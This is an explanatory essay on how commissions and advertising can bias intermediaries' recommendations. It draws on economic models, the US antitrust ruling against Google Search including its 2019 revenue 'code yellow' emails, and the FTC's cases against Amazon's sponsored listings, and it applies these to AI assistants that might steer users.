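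The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that users know *q* and that the intermediary can commit to it publicly. In the second row of the table, the intermediary earns the most, $310, by making perfect recommendations. But if nobody can observe how it chooses, it could send users to shops at random once all 100 have come, and earn $355. Users who understand this will expect random recommendations, the 30 least patient will stay away, and the intermediary will earn $250. That is $60 less than it would earn if it could prove that its recommendations were perfect.

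That gives an honest platform a selfish reason to welcome outside checks, if they are good enough for users to believe. But the prediction that users will stay away assumes they are suspicious. If users of an AI assistant are as trusting as the searchers in Pew's 2005 survey, the platform can get both the 100 users and the $355.

Charging users weakens an intermediary's motive to divert them. In the first row, diversion earns an extra $60 and drives away 30 users. If each user also paid a subscription of more than $2, the intermediary would lose more in subscriptions than it gained from diversion, ignoring anyone the fee itself put off. Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, likewise found that platforms charging for access have weaker incentives to divert search, though the incentive doesn't generally disappear. A service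 that only recommends, and that users can bypass, cannot charge as much as one that controls access, so it has a stronger incentive to divert.

In the 2009 draft of their paper, Hagiu and Jullien found that an intermediary that can offer different quality to different users does best by selling perfect recommendations to some and giving the rest recommendations no better than chance. If users can bypass the service, it has to give the bad version away free. The result is this extreme because the model has only two shops, and with more shops there could be versions in between. But it points to a problem with offering free and paid versions of an assistant, since people will pay more to avoid the free version if it is worse.

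Users in Hagiu and Jullien's model lose less than the traveller in the flight example. Someone sent to the wrong shop wastes an afternoon but eventually finds the right one, whereas a person who asks an assistant for a flight usually wants one answer and books it. The shopper can also see that the shop is the wrong one, while the traveller on the $420 flight gets no sign of the mistake.

### Commissions from competing sellers

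So far the payment to the intermediary has been fixed. In practice, competing sellers choose how much to offer. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, modelled an adviser who recommends one of two products to a customer who cannot tell which is more suitable. The sellers, A and B, first set their commissions and then their prices. The adviser judges how likely A's product is to suit the customer better and makes a recommendation. The customer then decides whether to buy.

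The adviser also cares, to some extent, about getting it right. Call this concern *w*: it is the amount by which a suitable sale is better for the adviser than an unsuitable one, before counting commissions. It could come from fear of a fine, fear of losing future business, or conscience. The adviser recommends A if the probability that A is more suitable is at least

½ − (*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>) / 2*w*

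where *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> are the commissions. If they are equal, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit. If A pays $42 more and *w* is $100, the adviser recommends A whenever there is at least a 29% chance that it is the better match. If *w* is $42 or less, the adviser always recommends A.

The two flights in the original example are equally suitable, so the probability is 50% and any difference in commission would determine which one the adviser recommends. This kind of adviser cares whether the product suits the customer, but not what it costs. A doctor who would never prescribe the wrong drug might still prescribe an expensive brand over an identical cheap one. A platform that tests its assistant for accurate or suitable answers could miss this kind of steering.

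#### How commissions can cancel out

When the two sellers have the same costs, they offer the same commission and the adviser gives unbiased advice, even if the adviser barely cares about suitability. Commissions are then high, but they favor neither seller because they are equal. The sellers pay them out of their profits, since they already charge as much as customers will pay. This result is the best theoretical reason to doubt that an assistant that takes commissions must give bad advice.

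It requires every suitable seller to pay about the same amount. In the flight example, one airline pays and the other does not. A small hotel or a public health service may be unable to pay for referrals, in which case no rival bid cancels the commission.

If seller A has lower costs, it earns more per sale, so it offers a higher commission and gets more recommendations. This is efficient up to a point. Suppose the right match is worth $100 more to a customer than the wrong one, and A's product costs $20 less to make. Recommending A is then efficient whenever there is at least a 40% chance that it fits. Commissions push advisers toward this threshold, whereas they would otherwise ignore costs. But efficiency here includes the sellers' profits as well as the customer's benefit. Customers gain nothing from the improvement, because sellers in this model charge them the full value they expect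 from the product.

An airline may be able to pay a $42 commission because it runs cheaper planes, or because the passengers who book through the assistant never see the $300 fare. The argument for commissions applies only if the money comes from lower costs.

#### What disclosure does

When customers cannot see commissions, a seller can pay for more recommendations without lowering its price. When they can, they give less weight to a recommendation that the seller has paid more for, so the seller has to cut its price to make the sale. Disclosure therefore lowers commissions. Surprisingly, this can make advice less efficient, because the low-cost seller's commission falls more than its rival's and the low-cost seller loses recommendations. That loss is harmful if the adviser cares a lot about suitability, since the low-cost seller was already getting too few recommendations. If the adviser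 cares little, that seller was getting too many, and disclosure helps. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, a plain-language account of the research, describes disclosure as good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter.

An assistant whose users rarely discover bad advice is closer to that case. But Inderst and Ottaviani acknowledge that the benefit also depends on customers drawing the right conclusion from the numbers, and that sellers can reward advisers in ways that no disclosure rule covers, such as training courses at expensive resorts.

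Inderst and Ottaviani also made the adviser's concern depend on future business. An adviser who loses the right to practise after an unsuitable sale also loses the commissions they expected to earn later, so higher future commissions make advisers less responsive to today's. The same reasoning applies to the $500 user. The restraint weakens when advisers expect their market to shrink or competition to get tougher. Inderst and Ottaviani give the example of British pensions, where commissions rose after the government opened the market at the end of the 1980s and allegations of widespread misselling followed, though they note that many other factors were at work.

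This restrains anyone only if someone finds out that the sale was unsuitable. In their model, everyone finds out at the end of each period. But with a credence good, such as insurance, the customer may never know. MacLeod compared ways of enforcing contracts that cannot cover everything, and found that how well repeat purchase works depends heavily on the characteristics of the good or service.

Evidence from actual commission reforms is mixed. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, studied a highly regulated retirement market before and after two policy changes that narrowed the gap between commissions on different products. Some changes in what customers bought were consistent with biased advice, but others were harder to explain. Customers paid these commissions, which were transparent, so the results are only a rough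 guide to the effects of hidden payments from sponsors.

### When bias leaves users better off

In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, sellers compete for the adviser's favour. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, found that what a seller does once it has that favour depends on whether sellers and users want the same things. They call it congruence when they do and conflict when they don't.

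Suppose two travel guides earn money from each visit, and each could add better maps for $50,000. Readers would like the maps and stay longer, which would earn the guide an extra 10 cents per visit. A guide with 400,000 visits would gain only $40,000, so it would not make them. If an intermediary favours that guide and sends it 600,000 visits, the maps earn $60,000 and are worth making. This is a case of congruence, meaning that what is good for the reader is also good for the guide. Because the favoured guide now has better maps than its rival, users can end up better off than with an unbiased intermediary, but they can also end up worse off if too many of them would have preferred the other guide.

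A higher fare benefits the airline and hurts the passenger, so their interests conflict. An airline that knows the assistant will recommend it anyway has less reason to keep its fare down. De Cornière and Taylor found that when interests conflict in this way, the favoured company charges more and bias harms consumers. The harm in the flight example might therefore exceed $120 in the long run, because the $420 fare could rise.

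This distinction is useful for AI assistants because they make recommendations in both kinds of market. An assistant that sends more readers to one news site than another may give that site a reason to improve. Recommendations for flights, loans or insurance mostly involve conflict, because price is a large part of what the user cares about. De Cornière and Taylor also found that how well a remedy works depends on which case applies, so a single rule for all recommendations could do harm in some markets.

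De Cornière and Taylor's earlier paper, *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (2014), is about ownership. In their model, a search engine sends users to publishers and competes with those publishers for advertisers. Even if it owns no publishers, it favours those that show few ads, because a page full of ads gives advertisers another way to reach the same people. Users may like that bias because they find ads a nuisance. If the search engine buys a publisher, it may start to favour its own pages, but it also earns more from each additional user and so has more reason to keep users happy. De Cornière and Taylor show that bias can fall as a result. The examples of American and United caution against relying on this effect, though travel agencies could not easily leave them.

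The model in Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2017) is closest to Brin and Page's worry about missing airline homepages. In it, a monopoly search engine can worsen its organic results to make display ads on other websites less effective, so that merchants pay more for ads beside the search results. It can also give too little weight to relevance when it auctions those ads, which favours merchants with high profit margins. Only the need to attract people to search at all limits what it does.

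### Competition, second opinions and repeat business

Economic models differ on whether competition makes platforms serve users better. In Klein and Leffler's model, competition that eliminates profits also removes the reason to be honest. Hagiu and Jullien found that the effect depends on whether platforms compete for users or for shops. If shops deal with every platform and each user picks one, platforms have to win over users, and recommendations become accurate. If users visit every platform and each shop deals with only one, platforms have to win over shops, and diversion might be worse than under a monopoly.

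Airline reservation systems, which competed for travel agencies, had already shown something similar. On this reasoning, an assistant faces the right kind of competition if it lists every airline and its users have no other assistant, while exclusive deals with airlines or shops would be a bad sign.

Asking a second assistant can therefore help the traveller who does it. But if everybody did, and airlines signed exclusive deals, no platform could gain much from being the most trusted. Hagiu and Jullien sketched these two extreme cases but did not work out the cases in between, where some users compare assistants and most do not.

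Even a few careful users can protect the rest if the platform has to give everyone the same answer. Similarly, Peitz (2025) found in *Inflated Recommendations* that if too few customers are picky about what they buy, the most profitable recommendations are only partly informative. Personalized answers remove the protection that careful users provide. If an assistant can tell who compares fares, it can give those people the $300 flight and steer the others, and the careful users will report that it works well.

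A general assistant differs most from the businesses in these models in how often its customers return. Klein and Leffler expect less cheating the sooner customers buy again. People buy life insurance perhaps once, but they may use the assistant that recommended it every day, to write letters or fix a spreadsheet. A platform caught steering on insurance could lose all of that business, so *V* is large even when the purchase is rare. But this range of uses also makes steering harder to punish. A user who gets good help with forty tasks and a poor deal on the forty-first will probably keep using the assistant, and may trust it more on the next purchase because of the other forty.

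## Google Search after dominance, 2012 to 2026

In the economic models, a platform treats its users well because it could otherwise lose them. In 2020 Google studied how its revenue would change if its search results got significantly worse. The study became evidence in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought that year. In August 2024, after a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google was a monopolist and had broken the law to remain one.

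### Market share and defaults

In 2009 Google handled 80% of searches in the United States. By 2020 it handled nearly 90%, and almost 95% on phones. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had about 6%. US law allows a company to become that large by having a better product, so the case depended on what Google had done to keep its share.

Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla, phone networks and others a share of the advertising revenue from searches on their devices and browsers in return for making it the default search engine. These payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The contracts covered about half of all US searches, and another fifth went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded themselves.

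Mehta found that the contracts shut rivals out of much of the market. A search engine improves with data on what people search for and which results they click, so a company with few users struggles to catch up. He also found that most people keep the default search engine. Bing is the default on Microsoft's Edge browser and has about 80% of searches there, compared with 6% overall. That gap overstates the effect of the default, since people who prefer Google have an extra reason to install Chrome, but it is hard to explain by preference alone.

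Google replied that Apple and the others chose it because it was best, and that anyone could switch in a few clicks. Mehta agreed with the first point, calling Google "the industry's highest quality search engine". But Apple could not realistically refuse the deal. Eddy Cue, who negotiated it for Apple, testified that no price Microsoft could offer would have persuaded Apple to make Bing the default. Defaults also appeared to matter a great deal, since Google estimated that it would lose 60–80% of its iPhone and iPad searches if it lost the default position on Apple devices.

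### How Google raised ad prices

Google sells search ads by auction, so it has no price list that would show an increase. It raised prices by adjusting the auction's formula through settings that its staff called "knobs". One knob, "squashing", raised the price the winner paid by making the runner-up look stronger than it was.

In the earlier auction for searches about flights to Denver, Airline B beat Airline A with a score of $0.06 to $0.04 and paid $0.67 a click. If Google treats A's click rate as 2.5% instead of 2%, A's score rises to $0.05 and B must pay $0.83 a click. B's ad still appears in the same place and gets 60 clicks per thousand searches, but Google collects $50 for them instead of $40.

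Another knob sometimes swapped the top two ads at random if their scores were close, so an advertiser who wanted to be sure of winning had to bid more. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of trial exhibits, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2023), includes a document titled "Randomization we can explain to advertisers". Unlike squashing, the swapping also affects users, because they sometimes get the ad that fewer of them want.

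Government lawyers argued that Google had profitably raised prices by 5% or more, and that advertisers with good alternatives would have gone elsewhere. In testimony quoted on the U.S. Department of Justice's slides, Google's Adam Juda accepted that the new prices were higher than the old ones but preferred to call them "better prices or more fair prices". Google also argued that its ads had improved, so advertisers were getting more for their money. Mehta was not persuaded, and found that Google could raise the price of text ads without meaningful constraint from competitors. He did not find that it had a monopoly over search advertising as a whole, where it competes with companies such as Amazon.

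Advertisers paid these increases directly. An airline may recover the extra 16 cents a click through its fares, but the ruling doesn't show how much reached consumers. The increases do show that advertisers, like users, had few alternatives to Google. Sellers who pay for influence over users therefore may not be the ones who gain from it.

### What worse results would cost

In a 2020 study, Google found that it would not lose search revenue even if it significantly reduced the quality of its results. Mehta treated this as evidence of monopoly power, comparable to the power to raise prices. A company with strong competitors would expect to lose revenue after such a decline. In terms of the earlier condition, *d* × *V* > *g*, the study suggests that *d*, the share of users who would leave, was very small.

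The study concerned what Google could do without serious harm to its business. Google answered the wider charge by pointing to its improvements to Search. Ben Gomes, who ran Search until 2020, testified for the company about them, particularly those on phones. Mehta accepted that Google had kept innovating, but a monopolist can innovate too, and he did not think the improvements disproved Google's power.

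Worse results can raise revenue for a while. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a bug at Bing that gave a test group of users very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% because people had to try again, and revenue per person rose by more than 30% because the ads became more attractive by comparison. The Microsoft researchers recommended judging a search engine by how often people come back rather than by the number of searches or short-term revenue.

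In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, all at Google, reported long experiments in which some users saw more ads, or worse ones, than others. Users who saw bad ads learned to ignore ads and kept ignoring them afterwards. Once Google accounted for the clicks it lost this way, it halved the number of search ads on phones, expecting to break even in the long run.

This is good evidence against the view that a dominant platform always exploits its users more. But the restraint was narrow, because Google was protecting people's willingness to click on ads, which it could measure. The calculation would not have protected them from slightly worse organic results, as long as they kept searching and clicking.

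### The 2019 code yellow

Google says it separates the staff who run Search from those who sell ads so that revenue does not influence the results. Emails from early 2019 show how a revenue shortfall affected that separation.

On 5 February 2019 two advertising executives, Shiv Venkataraman and Jerry Dischler, declared a "code yellow" for search revenue, Google's term for a problem urgent enough to take people off other work. The text survives in an email chain by Fisher and Dischler (2019), *Search revenue code yellow*, because Darin Fisher of the Chrome team forwarded it to Gomes. The two executives gave three reasons for the shortfall:

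- The number of searches was growing much more slowly than forecast, especially on desktop computers, and Chrome might be partly responsible.
- Changes meant to increase revenue were slightly behind the previous year's schedule.
- Some advertisers were spending less, including those in financial services and the car industry.

The emergency would end once revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the year's launches were on track. Venkataraman and Dischler asked recipients not to share the message, partly because "we also pride ourselves in not asking our teams to worry about revenue". They ran the effort from a mailing list named after the *Game of Thrones* character Cersei, because "search revenue code yellow" shortens to something that sounds like her name.

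Google's 2019 "Code Yellow" emergency lasted seven weeks. According to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), Google reassigned engineers from Search and Chrome to find out why searches had slowed. This was partly reasonable to investigate, since people may search less because a product has got worse, but Google ended the emergency when it met a revenue target.

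Gomes objected, writing to colleagues on 23 March that his team was "getting too close to the money", as Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was 'too involved with ads'* reports. He also pointed out that Google could easily increase searches in ways that were bad for users, such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. Bing's bug had accidentally caused such an increase.

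#### The address bar

The dispute became more concrete that spring. About seven months earlier, the Chrome team had changed the browser's address bar in a way that users liked but that reduced the number of Google searches. In emails that Dischler (2019), in *Important SQV Update*, sent and received between 30 April and 3 May, executives discussed undoing it. (SQV stands for search query volume.)

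Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, opposed the idea. He wrote that everyone agreed going back would be worse for users. He offered to make up the lost searches with other changes, such as improving the suggestions in the address bar and making Search more prominent there. Nick Fox, a senior colleague on the Search side, thought the new address bar was better but doubted that it mattered much to people's overall experience of Chrome. He thought the sums involved were large, and he worried mainly that overruling the Chrome team would cause resentment.

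Dischler then wrote a long appeal. He said the sales staff would miss their quota for a second quarter, the share price would suffer, and the advertising team was already "shaking the cushions" for launches that would help. He expected a new mobile layout, due by the end of May, to be "very revenue positive" but not enough. He wanted more searches from Chrome quickly, and asked whether it was worth reconsidering the rollback or making small changes such as moving the search box to a more visible spot. He also wrote that he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and did not want to poison any team's culture.

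The exchange ends with the rollback undecided. It is the best evidence in the case of a conflict between revenue and users' interests, because the people involved described the conflict themselves. It also shows what held them back. Sabharwal argued that small improvements keep people using Chrome, and that Google would lose far more searches if those users left. This is the *V* in the economists' condition, which he had to defend against a quarterly target. Each man had either mentioned Edge as a competitor or been copied on a discussion of it. Chrome users could switch to Edge, but searchers had less reason to leave Google.

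But the emails concern a browser's address bar and the layout of a page, and nobody in them proposes making organic results worse to sell more ads. On 22 May Google introduced a new mobile design that removed the coloured outline from the ad label and put a small icon in the same place on each organic result. This could be the layout Dischler mentioned, since the timing fits, but he did not describe it.

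#### Zitron's reading and Google's reply

In April 2024 the writer Edward Zitron drew on these emails in *The Man Who Killed Google Search*. He blamed Prabhakar Raghavan, who led advertising in 2019 and took over Search from Gomes in 2020, for the death of Google Search, which he dated to the day of the code yellow. According to beSpacific's summary of his argument, a major update to the ranking system in March 2019 then sent visitors back to sites that Google had earlier suppressed as spam.

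Google called the claim about the March update "baseless speculation". It said the update was meant to improve results and did not weaken its spam protection, and that its advertising systems do not affect organic results.

Zitron is right that the advertising side put pressure on Search and that its leader later ran both. The rest of his argument relies on timing, but an update during the code yellow was not necessarily caused by it, and no published email connects the two. He also focuses too much on Raghavan. Venkataraman and Dischler declared the emergency, and Raghavan was one of the people who received their email. Google's reply is also incomplete, because executives who want more searches can influence organic results without the ad systems, by choosing what the Search team works on.

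### Whether the results got worse

Complaints about Google's results were common by the early 2020s, but few researchers had measured whether the results had become worse. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed 7,392 searches for product reviews, such as "best headphones", for a year on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They chose product reviews because a reviewer can earn a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something, an arrangement known as affiliate marketing.

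Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, but most of the high-ranking ones did. Pages near the top also made heavier use of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of designing pages to rank highly, than pages lower down, and they showed signs of poorer writing. Google's ranking updates helped only temporarily. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that "search engines seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game that is SEO spam", as quoted in *Google search result quality getting worse due to 'SEO spam'* (2024).

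Google responded that product reviews were a narrow test, and that its results had improved during the year and were better than those of the other two search engines. Both points are fair. The study's data also covers only a year starting in late 2022, so it can't show whether results were better in 2012. The study measured features of pages, not whether readers ended up with good products.

#### Spam, a changing web, and Google's own choices

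Outsiders trying to exploit the rankings are the more likely cause of the poor results Bevendorff and colleagues saw on Google. If the main cause were that Google had stopped fearing competition, Bing's results should have looked better, and they didn't. (DuckDuckGo takes many of its results from Bing, so it adds little to the comparison.) Fortune (2024) put the search optimisation business at $76 billion a year, and described scammers using pages full of affiliate links to sell worthless products. These pages also steer users, but the shop pays the website, and Google may get nothing.

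Google's incentives still affect how hard it fights spam. In March 2024 it announced new rules against mass-produced pages and against sites that rent out their reputation to unrelated content. It later said that these and other changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. The figure is Google's own, but a cut that large suggests that Google could have removed much of the spam earlier. The 2020 study suggests why it might not have done so. Google's definition of spam is also disputed. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the rule on rented reputation unfairly demotes news publishers, who earn money from such content.

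The web that Google searches has also changed. In *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center found that 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Much discussion has moved from public forums to apps that search engines cannot read. Language models have also made text easier to produce. The marketing company Graphite estimated in 2025 that software was writing about half of newly published articles, but that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google. These figures are rough because programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, but they suggest that most AI-written articles had not reached the top results.

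Google has made some changes that no advertiser paid for, such as answering many searches with a summary written by AI. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed such a summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. The summaries may be an improvement for people who get their answer without clicking. But websites that lose readers have less reason to publish the material that future summaries will draw on.

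The clearest official finding that Google biased its search results concerns its shopping service. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing that service at the top of the page while demoting rival price-comparison sites. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission closed an investigation into similar complaints in January 2013 because it thought Google could plausibly justify the changes as improvements for users. The two agencies applied different laws, and many of the demoted sites offered little beyond links to shops. But Google exempted its own service from the tests that demoted the others, and by then its service consisted of paid listings. Because the bias affected the organic results, labeling ads could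 not have fixed it.

### Paying people to use Bing

Google told the court that people stay because its search engine is better. Judge Mehta thought that defaults and habit were also responsible. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations in a field experiment with US desktop users.

Researchers asked some Google users to actively choose between search engines, and Bing's share rose by just 1.1 percentage points. Many more people should have left if they had stayed with Google only because changing the setting was a nuisance. Switching costs in the ordinary sense, the few clicks that Google's executives often mentioned, therefore explained very little of why people stayed with Google.

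Other Google users accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks. Their opinion of Bing improved, and 33% chose to keep using it afterwards. They could have tried Bing for free at any time before then, but had not. For a third group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing and let people change it back. Many never did, apparently because they gave little thought to which search engine they were using.

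A third of the people who tried Bing preferred it. Google's quality explains much of its market share, but so do users' mistaken beliefs and inattention. In the researchers' model, correcting both would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points and bring users a modest benefit of about $6 per person a year. That estimate assumes that neither search engine changes, so it leaves out the benefit that matters most here, which is whatever Google would do to keep its users if it had to worry about losing them.

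The experiment is the most direct evidence so far on why people rely on Google. Participants had stopped comparing search engines, though hardly any were locked in, so they would have noticed only a large fall in Google's quality relative to Bing's. However, the researchers did not test this by making anyone's results worse, and people who ignore a better alternative might still react to an obvious decline in a product they use every day.

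Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business before Raghavan, learned how strong this inattention is when he competed with Google. He co-founded Neeva, an ad-free subscription search engine, and closed it to consumers in 2023. An honest competitor cannot put pressure on a dominant search engine if nobody tries it, and Ramaswamy and his co-founder wrote that getting people to try a new search engine at all had been harder than persuading them to pay.

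### The remedies and the appeals

In September 2025 Mehta rejected the Justice Department's request to make Google sell Chrome. He also let Google keep paying for default positions, because a ban would have badly hurt companies that rely on the money, such as Mozilla. But he prohibited exclusive contracts for Search and for Google's AI assistant, Gemini, and that December he limited default deals to one year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on what users search for and click on.

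Using Microsoft's records, Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly, which gives reason to doubt that the data alone will change much. In their model, policies that expose people to a different search engine have far larger effects. They estimated that a compulsory choice screen, which Mehta rejected, would have had little effect.

Mehta was cautious partly because of AI assistants. Chatbots had barely featured when the case began, but by 2025 investors were putting enormous sums into products that people could use instead of a search engine, and he thought this competition might achieve more than a judge could. The Transportation Department reasoned similarly in 2004, when it trusted the internet to deter bias on reservation screens.

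Google appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing order in the meantime. The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeal in February.

In one of his less noticed orders, Mehta required Google to publicly disclose material changes to its text ad auctions, so that advertisers can see when it adjusts the formula to raise prices. He ordered no equivalent disclosure for users and gave no order about how Google ranks organic results. The government proved that Google could let its results get worse without losing users, but because it had sued over the exclusion of rivals, it didn't have to prove that Google had done so.

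## Amazon's product search and its sponsored listings, 2012 to 2026

Google studied what worse search results would cost it, but in September 2023 the FTC and 17 states accused Amazon of actually making its results worse by filling them with ads, and of earning more as a result. Unlike Google, Amazon has an immediate financial reason to keep its results useful. It takes a cut of the sales in its store, so it loses money the same day if a shopper gives up and leaves.

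### How ads came to share the results page

Amazon's product search originally favoured items with many good reviews and high rates of clicks and purchases. Amazon (2026), in a public reply to an FTC lawsuit, says this made new products hard to find. People searching for a phone cable saw cables that had sold well for years, and ads introduced them to portable chargers.

Amazon dates its first store ads to 2006, while Fortune (2023) dates its entry into advertising to about 2012. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) puts the turning point in 2014, when Amazon began auctioning places on the results page and its founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives "to go big, very big" on ads. Some of these ads appear above the results, while others, called Sponsored Products, appear among them and look much like them apart from a label. Amazon's documents described ads "designed to blend into the shopping experience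 and look like merchandising".

By 2017, ads filled the top of the search results page, according to the complaint. On a phone, shoppers often see only ads until they scroll, and 70% of shoppers never go past the first page.

Amazon's US advertising revenue was $1 billion in 2015, according to the complaint. Its worldwide advertising revenue rose from $29 billion in 2021 to $68.6 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports advertising revenue of $19.64 billion for the third quarter of 2026, nearly 10% of Amazon's sales. Growth slowed from 26% in the second quarter to 11% in the third, after Amazon moved its Prime Day sale to June. These totals include ads on Prime Video, so search ads are only part of the recent growth.

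### The FTC's allegations about "defects"

Amazon's staff call an ad a defect if it has little or nothing to do with the search. One executive collected examples, including a Los Angeles Lakers shirt advertised to someone looking for a Seahawks shirt, and buck urine, a hunting lure, in the first sponsored result for "water bottles". The FTC alleges that Bezos told executives to "[a]ccept more defects" because the extra ads earned more than Amazon lost by annoying shoppers. Amazon's experiments allegedly confirmed that profits rose even when a larger share of ads were defects.

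Amazon then added a "cost of defect" to its ad auction, according to the complaint. If an irrelevant ad earns $30 per thousand searches but loses Amazon $10 in profit because some shoppers give up, a $10 charge for the defect still leaves Amazon $20 better off, so the auction accepts the ad. If the ad also wastes five seconds per search, shoppers lose almost an hour and a half in total. Like Google's cut in phone ads, the charge protects shoppers only from harm that also reduces the company's profit, so their lost time affects the auction only if it makes them buy less.

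The complaint says senior executives rejected stronger limits, with guidance that advertising "should not be constrained by additional guardrails" such as relevance to the search. They also gave the advertising team control of a tool that could set how many places on the page went to ads. One executive compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse.

In 2018, Amazon's economists found that the typical sponsored product cost more than the organic results next to it, and that some cost at least twice as much. The size of the gap is redacted in the public version of the complaint. A sponsored product may be good enough to justify its higher price, but the economists worried that as ads took up more of the page, "it becomes harder for customers to undo price effects" by finding something cheaper.

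Another internal study found that more ads led to fewer purchases and more abandoned searches, but concluded that advertising revenue far outweighed these losses "in the short term". The complaint also cites press reports that Amazon's engineers found only a small drop in the number of customers who bought something.

#### Recommendations for Amazon's own products

The complaint describes a box labelled as an expert recommendation, which is closer to what an AI assistant could do. The box first showed the product that reviewers at other websites, such as Wirecutter, considered best. After Amazon bought the doorbell maker Ring, Ring's staff complained that the box recommended competitors' doorbells. The head of Amazon's search team objected to changing it, and a colleague wrote that the dispute "feels like one battle in the war for Amazon['s] soul".

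According to the complaint, the search team lost, and Amazon blocked certain competing products from the recommendation box. Where Amazon sold its own product, it showed an expert recommendation only if that product was included. A search for tablets, for example, would bring up no expert recommendation that left out the Kindle. Each recommendation shown could be genuine, so a shopper could not see the bias without knowing about the missing ones.

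#### Amazon's reply and the trial

An Amazon spokesman called the claim that the company's leaders told staff to accept more defects "grossly misleading and taken out of context", according to Marketing Dive. He cited Kantar research in which most consumers found Amazon's ads relevant and useful. That is some evidence that people don't mind the ads, but it doesn't show whether the ads are better than the organic results they displaced.

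The quotations come from Amazon's own documents, but the FTC's lawyers chose them, and no court has yet decided what they show. The evidence may also be incomplete. In February 2026 the FTC asked the judge to assume that Amazon had used auto-deleting Signal chats to hide evidence, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. Amazon says it never hid anything.

Even a trial may not settle whether the ads harmed shoppers. The FTC's case is mainly about its claims that Amazon punishes sellers who charge less elsewhere and pushes sellers to use its warehouses. The FTC uses the ads as evidence that Amazon is a monopolist, by the same reasoning Judge Mehta applied to Google's 2020 study.

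Judge John Chun is due to hear the case in Seattle, without a jury, from 29 March 2027. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides answered each other's final pretrial requests on 25 November, with replies due on 23 December. The trial date could still change. Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether delays to a separate California trial should postpone it, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

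### What advertisers pay

In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states filed a second lawsuit, accusing Amazon of deceiving advertisers. Amazon had told them that the winner of an ad auction paid just enough to beat the next bidder. The FTC alleges that in 2019 Amazon secretly added a "soft reserve price", its own estimate of what the ad position was worth.

Suppose a seller bids $2.00 a click and would need $1.20 to beat the next ad. Under the rule Amazon had described, the seller pays about $1.20. A soft reserve of $1.80 raises the price to $1.80, and with a soft reserve of $2.50 the seller still wins but pays the full $2.00. The FTC says that winners of Sponsored Products auctions paid their full bid 30–40% of the time in 2021 and about 80% of the time in 2024. Google's "squashing" also raised the winner's price without changing who won.

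Amazon acknowledges using soft reserves, but says they are common in the industry and that advertisers bid according to results, regardless of what they have read about the auction. It also says that the average winning bid for these ads in search fell by half from 2019 to 2024, while the price per click stayed flat after inflation. Those figures partly fit the FTC's account, because if bids halve and prices don't, winners must be paying a much larger share of their bids. They also suggest that the typical click did not become more expensive, though it might have become cheaper without the reserves.

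The two sides disagree about whether shoppers paid any of this cost. The FTC's chairman said sellers had largely passed it on. Amazon replies that the FTC's own damages calculation assumes they passed on none of it. The 2023 complaint quotes an Amazon executive calling it "likely" that sellers' advertising costs would raise prices for customers.

Amazon's best argument that its ads serve shoppers is that it ranks them by relevance as well as by bid. In 2024 about 92% of the Sponsored Products ads it chose did not have the highest bid, and it estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see an ad they would consider clicking on than if it ranked by bid alone. Google's ad auction improved on GoTo's in the same way. Both comparisons are only with other ads, not with the organic results that the ads displace.

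### Attention rents and independent measurements

Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss have a theory about why a platform can profit from such a change. As a platform grows, it can use its control over what people see to take more from users, suppliers and advertisers. The three researchers call the proceeds "algorithmic attention rents". In economics, a rent is income from controlling something scarce, which here is a place near the top of the page.

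Suppose the top place in search results for "water bottle" is worth $100 in profit per thousand searches to one seller and $90 to another. If Amazon gives the first seller the place for free, that seller keeps the $100. If Amazon auctions it, the other seller bids up to $90, so the first must pay about $90 and keeps about $10. The shopper sees the same bottle in both cases. But if a third seller has the best bottle and a profit margin so thin that the top place is worth only $60 to them, the auction also moves the best bottle down the page.

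Sponsored listings depend on shoppers clicking on whatever is near the top. *Behind the Clicks* (Rock, Strauss and colleagues, 2023) found that four of the top five results on Amazon were typically ads, and that products in prominent places got more clicks even when they were more expensive or had worse ratings. Among those top five results, neither a higher price nor lower relevance significantly affected what people clicked on. Rock and colleagues conclude that shoppers tend to accept a product that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one.

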